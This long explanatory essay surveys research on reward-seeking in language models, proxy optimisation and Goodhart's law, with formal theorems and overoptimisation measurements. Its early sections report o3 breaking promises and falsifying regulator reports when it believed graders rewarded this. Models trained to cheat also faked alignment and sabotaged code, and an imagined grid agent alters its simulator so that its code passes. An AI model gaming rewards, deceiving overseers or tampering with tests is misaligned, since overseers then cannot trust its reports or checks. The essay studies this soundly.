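A gap of 100 percentage points would mean that the model always followed the grader, and a negative gap would mean that it tended to follow the users. The researchers gave users the opposite preference because a helpful model might otherwise infer that users like whatever graders reward. They conveyed these preferences through documents rather than a prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a prompt or recognise it as a test. To check the method, they trained three models, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each model had learned to please.

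*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports results mainly for OpenAI's o3, at several points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, on average across 14 coding evaluations. Its preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

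Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without the tool. One set of documents stated that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set stated that graders reward honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. The table gives the share of runs in which o3 broke its promise, out of about 300 in each case.

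| Point in training | Graders reward finishing | Graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the later point, o3's honesty depended mostly on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty. The four-step argument predicts this pattern, in which a value affects actions only as a means to the score. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

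The figures come from a version of o3 without the safety training that OpenAI's released model had. Most of the tests involved programming, where developers apply a great deal of reinforcement learning, and a model may be reward-seeking there but not in conversation. The method also can't be used to determine whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so Turner's question about what models ultimately value remains open. The results do show that, in some settings, expected reward can outweigh what the developers want.

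Redwood Research trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards by cheating on tests. The grader gap averaged 86 points in this version, compared with 33 in the original. The gap changed far less in a similar version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning does not always make models reward-seeking.

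The variety of training tasks may help explain the difference. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Physics problems strengthen the habit of checking units, but every kind of problem can strengthen the habit of working out what the grader will check. If developers spread the same number of problems over more subjects, each specialised habit gets less practice, while the general one gets just as much.

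*Physics of RL* finds in a toy model that reasoning about reward can dominate after training even if it is very rare at the start, provided the tasks are diverse enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when starting probability and diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor.

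But doing what the user intends is also a general strategy, so varied training should strengthen it too. It receives less reward than reward-seeking only where graders reward something the user would not want. If graders make few such mistakes, the outcome may depend mainly on which strategy was more common before reinforcement learning began.

### How far trained behaviour spreads

Training can also change behaviour that no grader has scored. In a study published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training, where it learned to cheat. The model also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, though the training had not rewarded any of this. Safety training on chat-like prompts produced good behaviour in similar chats, but the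 model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. Højmark and colleagues regard such prompts as a partial remedy, because the prompts can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

In a later Anthropic experiment, cheating spread much less to other behaviour. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model hacked and cheated readily, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it complied with such requests only when the researchers added a prompt saying that it would be graded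 and made a grader clearly visible.

The essay suggests that a model may treat cheating as a normal part of passing its training, so learning to cheat need not make it malicious in general. This fits the earlier finding that permission to cheat prevented most of the spread to other bad behaviour. In both experiments, what the model learned depended on more than which answers earned reward.

Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the training cases. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but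 did not improve results on separate audits. In this study, a high score on the trained cases was a poor guide to whether the model had acquired the value behind them.

OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being into its usual reinforcement learning. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* that the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking and deception, so a value rewarded in one subject can affect choices in another.

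Developers cannot rely on such generalisation. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic does a lot of this training, but Lindsey's statement is a judgement rather than a measured rate. It is consistent with the failure of the test-like examples in Kutasov's experiments, and it suggests that the successes came from particular methods rather than from a general property of language models.

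### Where the objective selects the actions

The claim that a system takes the highest-scoring actions is exactly true of a ranker that sorts by a formula. It is also true of the final step in a program that gets a hundred drafts from a language model and sends a customer the one a reward model scores highest. But the program can send only what the language model wrote, so if all hundred drafts are candid, the customer gets a candid message even if a misleading one would have scored higher. The claim is nearly true of AlphaZero, but AlphaZero examines only some of the possible moves and relies on estimates of where they lead.

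For a policy that acts without computing its score, the claim is an approximation. It is most accurate for actions that the policy tried often in training and that a grader scored consistently, such as ways of passing a coding test. In less familiar situations, a reward-seeking model may look for signs of what a grader would check, while the agent in the coin game keeps running right. A model that has acquired a broad concept of helpfulness may act on a value that no grader scored. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 includes cases close to each of these, and a developer would have to test a particular model to find out which describes it.

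The claim fails if the score never influences the system. Suppose a company uses a general language model to answer customers' questions and counts the resulting sales. If nobody uses the count to train the model, write its instructions or choose between its messages, the count cannot explain why the model misleads customers or tells them the truth.

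## What happens to values that the objective leaves out

If an objective selects a system's actions, as a ranking formula does, a value it omits could in principle end up at any level. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge.org, that when a system optimises a function of many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result terrible. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

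Suppose a program schedules delivery vans and scores each schedule by the number of parcels delivered per day. The program also sets the length of the drivers' lunch breaks. Every minute cut from lunch is another minute of driving, so the highest-scoring schedule has no lunch at all. If the program also chose the colour of the vans, the score would be the same for every colour, because colour has no effect on deliveries. Whether an omitted variable is set to an extreme value, as Russell says it often will be, therefore depends on whether it uses up something that the rewarded variables require.

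### Features, a budget and a floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of this idea. It describes the state of the world as a list of *n* features, such as how happy people are or how varied a feed is, and has four other parts:

- True utility, *U*, depends on all *n* features. It rises if any feature rises while the others stay the same.
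- Proxy utility, *Û*, depends on only some of the features, and rises with each of those.
- The cost, *C*, rises with every feature, and a state is feasible only if *C* ≤ 0. This represents limits on money, time or attention, which prevent every feature from being high at once.
- Each feature has a lower bound, the lowest value it can take.

A person gives the proxy to a machine, which then moves the world through a series of feasible states that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an optimisation sequence. They require the sequence's proxy utility to approach the highest feasible value, but assume almost nothing else about the sequence. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a forerunner of the model in economics, studies an employer who has several tasks for a worker, or one task with several dimensions.

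Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a feed that has four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the features can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

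If no feature can fall below zero, the feed that maximises the proxy has about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality, no diversity or well-being, and a true utility of 14.1. The best feed has 5 units of each of the four features and a true utility of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the optimisation from a starting feed with high diversity and well-being. True utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. Whichever two features they put in the proxy, true utility eventually dropped below its starting value.

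Designers may also omit a feature on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to a contract whose parties leave a gap because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Omitting the feature is reasonable if it doesn't fall too far before the objective is revised.

### Why omitted features fall as far as they can

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if an optimisation sequence converges to a feasible state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state. The proof is by contradiction:

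1. Suppose the sequence settles at a state where some omitted feature is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower that feature slightly. Proxy utility stays the same, because it does not depend on the feature, but the cost falls.
3. Use the saving to raise a rewarded feature. The cost function has no sudden jumps, so a small enough increase is always affordable.
4. The new state is feasible and has higher proxy utility. The first state therefore did not maximise the proxy, and the sequence could not have settled there.

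In the van schedule, step 2 shortens lunch by a minute and step 3 uses that minute for driving. The optimiser can repeat these steps until the lunch break is gone.

This proof does not use true utility, so the omitted feature falls to its lower bound however much people value it, and would do so even if they disliked it. The theorem therefore does not show that anyone ends up worse off. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, gives an example where nobody does. There are two features, *x* and *y*, whose sum can be at most 5. True utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. Each unit of *y* adds twice as much true utility as a unit of *x*, so true utility is highest when *x* is at its lower bound and *y* is as large as possible. Maximising the proxy leads to the same state.

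A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the model, objected that the assumptions about which quantities rise with which others are "doing a lot of work". The reviewer restated the theorem as saying that if moving in some direction always makes room for more reward, an optimal system will move as far in that direction as it can. This description is fair, and it makes the theorem easier to apply to a real system, because we can ask whether lowering the omitted value would make room for more reward.

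### Trading beauty for happiness

Neth's main example has two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Neither can fall below 0, and the budget is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

True utility is *x* + *y*. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. The table follows the edge of the feasible region from the best state to the one that maximises the proxy. Its last column gives the exchange rate at each point, 2^*x* divided by 2^*y*.

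| Happiness | Beauty | True utility | Beauty lost per extra unit of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 1.0 |
| 3.50 | 3.12 | 6.62 | 1.3 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4.0 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 11.3 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 19.0 |

At first, the gain in happiness nearly makes up for the lost beauty, and moving from 3.32 to 3.50 lowers true utility by only 0.02. Most of the damage comes at the end, when gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness means losing two units of beauty. Someone who cared about both features would have stopped at the top row, but the optimiser continues because the proxy gives no weight to beauty.

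Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility gained per unit of cost. When happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, beauty has four times the sensitivity of happiness, so people would want to spend the next part of the budget on beauty. Trading one feature for another starts to reduce true utility if each further unit of a feature is worth less than the one before, or costs more. In Neth's example, each further unit costs more but is worth the same.

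Whether people lose overall depends on the starting point. If the world starts at (3, 3), with true utility of 6, maximising the proxy reduces true utility to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), with true utility of 4, the same process raises it to 4.25. True utility rises in the second case because that world was using only 8 of its 20 units of budget, and maximising even a badly chosen proxy makes use of the rest.

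### When the model guarantees harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which every incomplete proxy can be ruinous. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of all states within the budget and at least that good, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact. A compact set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or brings utility below the chosen level.

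The condition holds if and only if the following is true of every proxy that leaves out at least one feature. For each feature left out and any level of utility, however low, there is a threshold such that, if the feature's lower bound is below it, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to that level or lower.

Neth's example meets the condition. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of stopping at 0, the proxy would reach its maximum at a happiness of 4.32, and true utility would be −5.68. Losing the extra ten units of beauty would raise happiness by about 0.07 units. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on general-purpose AI, describes the danger as optimisation giving up arbitrarily large amounts of the omitted features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. But the loss can be arbitrarily large only if the omitted feature can fall without limit.

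Neth's first objection is that the theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. A world that starts at (2, 2) gains from proxy optimisation because beauty cannot fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −0.3, the same world would finish at 3.96, slightly worse than it started. Applying the theorem to a real case therefore requires working out how low the omitted value could fall.

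He also objects that the condition excludes any utility function with a lower bound, since the theorem guarantees arbitrarily low utility and such a function never goes that low. Neth rescales true utility in the same example to lie between 0 and 1, using the formula 1/(1 + e^−(*x* + *y*)). This preserves the order of all the states, so optimising the proxy still moves the world from (3, 3) to a worse state. But the compactness condition fails, because every state has utility above 0, however little beauty it contains. Since the proxy does harm here even though the condition fails, the condition does not identify what makes proxies harmful.

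A different model supports Neth on this point. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, keep true reward between −1 and 1 and still derive catastrophic outcomes, which they define as clearly worse than those of a policy chosen with no information. They prove that avoiding such outcomes with a highly capable system requires a proxy that contains an enormous amount of information about what its designer wants. Their proof assumes that the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of others. Human preferences are more regular than that, so the amount needed in practice could be much smaller.

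### Two better conditions

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy drives all omitted features to their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it cannot produce a state with the highest true utility.

Neth defends this condition by imagining the features as people bargaining over a fixed sum, with the proxy representing only some of them. A fair settlement would not leave everyone else with nothing.

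Missing the best state is a mild failure, since the world can still improve. Neth's stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted feature starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. If this condition holds and the optimisation sequence converges, the world must end up worse than it began.

He illustrates this with a university department that judges its research by counting publications. The department may benefit from accepting slightly less significant papers if it gets many more of them. But if it publishes endless variations on one paper, no number of publications can make up for the loss of significance.

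In the happiness and beauty example, no state without beauty has a true utility above 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for the world that starts at (3, 3) and fails for the one at (2, 2). Minimal Balance holds for both.

Neth also defines two measures of the loss. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state that maximises the proxy. Actual proxy loss uses the starting state instead of the best feasible state.

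| Start | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 2.40 | −0.25 |

The ideal loss helps designers decide whether to use a better objective. If measuring beauty and including it in the objective would reduce utility by less than 2.40 units, they should do it. If it would reduce utility by more, the proxy is the better choice, though in the world that starts at (3, 3), leaving the world as it is would be better still.

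The two balance conditions also don't require beauty and happiness to have exact quantities. Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. Compactness, by contrast, can change if someone relabels the utility scale, as the squeezed example shows.

However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. If we grant that no feasible world without a certain feature is as good as the present one, the first theorem is enough to show that the proxy leads somewhere worse. The remaining disagreement is about which features are that important. It is easy to believe that drinkable water is that important to a city, but not that the colour of its delivery vans is. Many of the values that feeds and chatbots might neglect, such as variety or candour, are somewhere in between, and the model doesn't determine how much they matter.

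### Cases in which omitted values survive

The proof requires that lowering the omitted feature frees something the rewarded features can use. If happiness and beauty had separate budgets of 4 each, a system optimising the proxy would raise happiness to 4 and gain nothing by changing beauty. Beauty might drift up or down, but nothing would push it to an extreme. Similarly, the vase in the corner of the room survives a careless robot because breaking it wouldn't help the robot do its task.

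An omitted value can also rise because it is a by-product of a rewarded one. A delivery company that rewards its scheduling program for saving fuel will also get cleaner air, even if the objective doesn't include emissions. The model has no such by-products, because each feature has its own cost and the optimiser can lower one feature without lowering another. But a by-product is safe only while every good way of raising the score also produces it. If the company instead rewards low spending on fuel, and a cheaper, dirtier fuel comes on the market, the program will switch to that fuel and make the air worse.

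Factors outside the optimiser's control may keep an omitted value from falling. Neth notes that in the model, the optimiser causes every change in the world, whereas a real system controls only some of what people care about and cannot trade away a feature it has no power to lower. He warns against relying on this, because outside events could just as easily make things worse.

People can also limit the trade deliberately. If a rule forbids beauty from falling below 3, an optimiser starting at (3, 3) can raise happiness only to 3.58, which raises true utility from 6 to 6.58. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the optimiser keeps all omitted features constant, and the proxy values the remaining features as people would in those circumstances, then every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

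However, the designers would have to protect features they may not have thought of. Keeping everything constant can also be undesirable. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that a machine ordered to preserve the height of a growing tree would have to keep cutting it.

Optimisation may also stop early. Suppose that from (3, 3) the optimiser first uses up the spare budget and only then begins to trade beauty for happiness. True utility peaks at 6.58, when happiness has made a little under half of its possible gain. It falls back to its starting value of 6 when happiness has made 80% of that gain, so optimisation does net harm only if it continues past this point. Marklund and colleagues similarly prove that, in their own model, a proxy with very little information about the designer's wishes can still bring a benefit under the right amount of optimisation pressure. Training that leaves a language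 model well short of the highest possible reward may likewise stop before it does net harm.

Stopping early is safe only if the optimiser does not needlessly sacrifice omitted features along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the worst case, in which the machine begins by sharply reducing an omitted feature for a negligible gain. People can then avoid a loss only by switching it off at once. The results are better for an efficient machine, which lowers omitted features only as far as it must to raise rewarded ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep improving such a machine's results by updating its proxy as the world changes. Stopping early also requires someone to notice when to stop, which can be difficult because designers often omit a value they cannot measure well, making it hard to see that it has begun to fall.

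### What perfect knowledge of the omitted value changes

The optimiser would finish with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0 even if it could forecast beauty perfectly, because its objective gives beauty no weight. The feed likewise gave no weight to its forecasts of satisfaction.

Knowing about beauty may even speed up its loss. An optimiser that did not know it could trade beauty for happiness might start at (3, 3), use up the spare budget and stop at (3.58, 3), which is better than the start. To make the harmful trades, it has to know that reducing beauty frees up budget for happiness.

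Marklund and colleagues describe an imaginary coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which begin when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. As a result, the grid has fewer power cuts but a much greater risk of a catastrophic blackout. The agent does this harm because it understands the grid, whereas an agent that acted at random would probably do little harm because it would struggle to get any change to the code accepted.

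*The Policy Cliff* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models, whose training reward may omit part of what the designers want. Including a feature in the objective does not always protect it either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a restaurant agent that has accurate data on customer satisfaction and an objective that rises with it, but may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

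Knowledge of beauty would lead the optimiser to preserve it only if beauty affected happiness, much as disappointment affected the choices of the model that sold phone contracts only when it led to cancellations. If ugliness made people miserable, the optimiser would keep as much beauty as their happiness required, which might be much less than they wanted for its own sake.

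## Why a proxy that tracks a value can stop tracking it when optimised

Designers usually choose a proxy because it seems to correlate with the value they want. For example, readers often spend longer on posts they enjoy, and raters often prefer accurate answers. In ordinary conditions the proxy and the value rise and fall together, so a system that raises the proxy should at first raise the value too. How long this lasts depends on why the two are correlated and on the kinds of errors in the proxy.

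### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law.

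A proxy that matches the goal imperfectly is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If a feed ranks posts by predicted satisfaction, posts reach the top partly because they are good and partly because the model overrated them, so they tend to satisfy readers less than predicted. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Garrabrant and Abram Demski suggest that this is the easiest form to correct, because designers can use Bayes' theorem to allow for the error. A post with an average rating of 5.0 from three readers might then rank below one with 4.6 from three thousand.

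In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the proxy and the value were correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns from typical answers that longer ones are better. A language model trained against it may write answers far longer than any the raters saw, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this problem in other experiments, and Wang and colleagues still list verbosity among the reward hacks of current models.

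Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy does not cause the goal. Intervening on the proxy may then leave the goal unchanged, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains. For example, people open an app more often when its feed serves them well. If the company sends more notifications, people may open the app more often without the feed serving them any better.

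In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the proxy. For example, a creator who knows that comments raise a post's rank might end every video with "comment YES for part two". A language model could also game the reward model used to train it. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied in 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their measurements might not hold for stronger ones. The honesty of OpenAI's o3 came to depend on what it believed graders rewarded, which suggests that later models are closer to being able to game their reward models.

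### Ordinary errors and enormous ones

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Write the proxy score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the value of an option and *X* is an error independent of it. Suppose both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. For options with a score of *m*,

expected value = *m* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*))

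If the two variances are equal, the expected value is *m*/2. A high score requires high value, a large error or some of both, and here each contributes half on average. Selecting for higher scores therefore raises the expected value half as fast as the score, but never lowers it. If the error had three times the variance of the value, the expected value would rise a quarter as fast as the score.

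One way to apply optimisation pressure is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* drafts and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The first three columns of the table below show the results when value and error are both normally distributed with a variance of 1.

For the last column, suppose that one draft in a thousand, regardless of quality, also triggers a fault in the grader. The fault always adds an enormous bonus to the score, but the size of the bonus varies so much that the draft with the largest one wins.

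| Drafts | Highest score without the fault | Winner's value without the fault | Winner's value with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 100 drafts, there is about a 10% chance that at least one triggers the fault. With 10,000 it is almost certain, and the winner is then no better on average than a draft chosen at random. Someone who checked a few dozen drafts would probably never see the fault.

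The bonuses behave like a heavy-tailed error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows, so a very high total usually comes from one extreme value. A normal distribution is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results for both cases when error and value are independent. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then as the score required for selection rises, the expected value of the selected options approaches that of options chosen at random. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, that expected value rises without limit.

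*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which overoptimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The paper proves that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. A noisy proxy with modest errors can therefore be safer to optimise than one that is nearly always exact but occasionally wrong by a huge amount.

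### The penalty for straying from the original model

Trainers of language models try to limit such errors by penalising a policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy π and an original policy π₀,

KL divergence = Σ π(*y*) × log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

where the sum runs over every possible answer *y*. If the original model would give a certain answer once in a thousand times and the trained one always gives it, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. Training then maximises

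expected score − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge, where its errors should be small.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this may not work if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model produces answers with an error above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and a new policy produces them with probability 10/*t* but otherwise behaves as before. These answers alone add at least 10 points to the new policy's average score, since 10/*t* × *t* = 10.

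| *t* | Original share of such answers | New share | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |

As *t* grows, the gain in score stays above 10 while the penalty shrinks towards zero. In the second row, the policy gives its usual answers 99.99% of the time, so it can hardly be more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, meaning a very high score with no more value than before training. If the chance of a large error instead fell exponentially, as e^−*t*, the same approach would require a divergence of about 10 in either row.

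This proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, possibly along with value. For light-tailed, independent errors, they prove that weakening the penalty can raise value without limit.

They also tested whether the scores of two open reward models were heavy-tailed. A small model's scores on random text looked roughly normally distributed, as did the scores of Starling, a model with 7 billion parameters, on text written by another language model. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify. In a search for text with extremely high Starling scores, the best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the original model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only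 about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13. The search could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, but it found no sign of errors heavy-tailed enough for catastrophic Goodhart.

Even when errors are light-tailed, a proxy can stop tracking value if the error depends on the value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, value is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Answers with a value between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a variance of 4, while all other answers are scored exactly. The errors average zero at every level of value, so the proxy is unbiased. But an answer that scores 5 almost always has a value between −1 and 1 and a large positive error, because answers worth 5 are far rarer. The expected value is about 0.9 for a score of 2 and only about 0.3 for a score of 5. A developer would therefore want to know at which levels of value a reward model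 makes errors, as well as how large the errors are.

### What counts as reward hacking

Formal definitions of reward hacking differ over how badly optimisation has to go wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first one. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′)

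where *J* is the total reward a policy can expect. In other words, a system could improve its score by switching to a policy that serves people worse.

They illustrate this with a cleaning robot in a house that has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner prefers. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy score while lowering the owner's.

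This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. One policy might clean the attic with probability 0.6 and clean nothing else. Another might always clean the kitchen and also clean the attic with probability 0.5. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, 1.5 to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary continuously like this, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

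For a finite list of policies, they prove that less trivial unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem. Each policy has a set of visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each situation. The theorem holds only if these sets do not all lie on a single line.

The definition of hackability counts every disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, including ones that would never arise in training. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, even though this omission is not a practical concern for a robot learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues accept that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Since nearly every learned reward model is hackable, knowing that one is hackable does not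 help a developer predict whether it will cause trouble.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Their definition has two parts:

- The proxy must be correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces.
- Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns.

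Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When they trained the cars to maximise average speed, this correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under ordinary driving. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

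*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also ignores lost opportunities, so a new feed that is slightly better than the old one does not count as hacking, even if the proxy ruled out a feed that would have been far better. Whether a system counts as hacking also depends on the base policy, since almost any optimised system will compare well with a terrible one.

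Laidlaw and colleagues prove that subtracting a suitable penalty from the proxy guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be weaker when the proxy and true reward are more strongly correlated. They recommend replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which adds up the squared change in each probability divided by the original probability. This heavily penalises a policy for making extremely rare answers much more common. In the two rows of the heavy-tailed table, the KL divergence was 0.15 and 0.002, but the chi-squared divergence would be about 100,000 and 10 million.

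They compare the situations the two policies reach as well as the actions they take, because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. Penalties that included this comparison produced better results on the true reward in all of their test environments.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

Measuring overoptimisation requires a measure of true value, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores for their answers.

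The gold score typically rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves were

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 drafts per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

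Larger proxy reward models and more training data produced higher gold scores. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Overoptimisation was no worse with a larger language model. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that the KL result may depend on their settings.

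Normally distributed errors that are independent of value can slow the rise of the gold score but cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on value, so that the answers the proxy overrates tend to have features people dislike. Both explanations could be true, because answers unlike the training data may be both overrated and bad.

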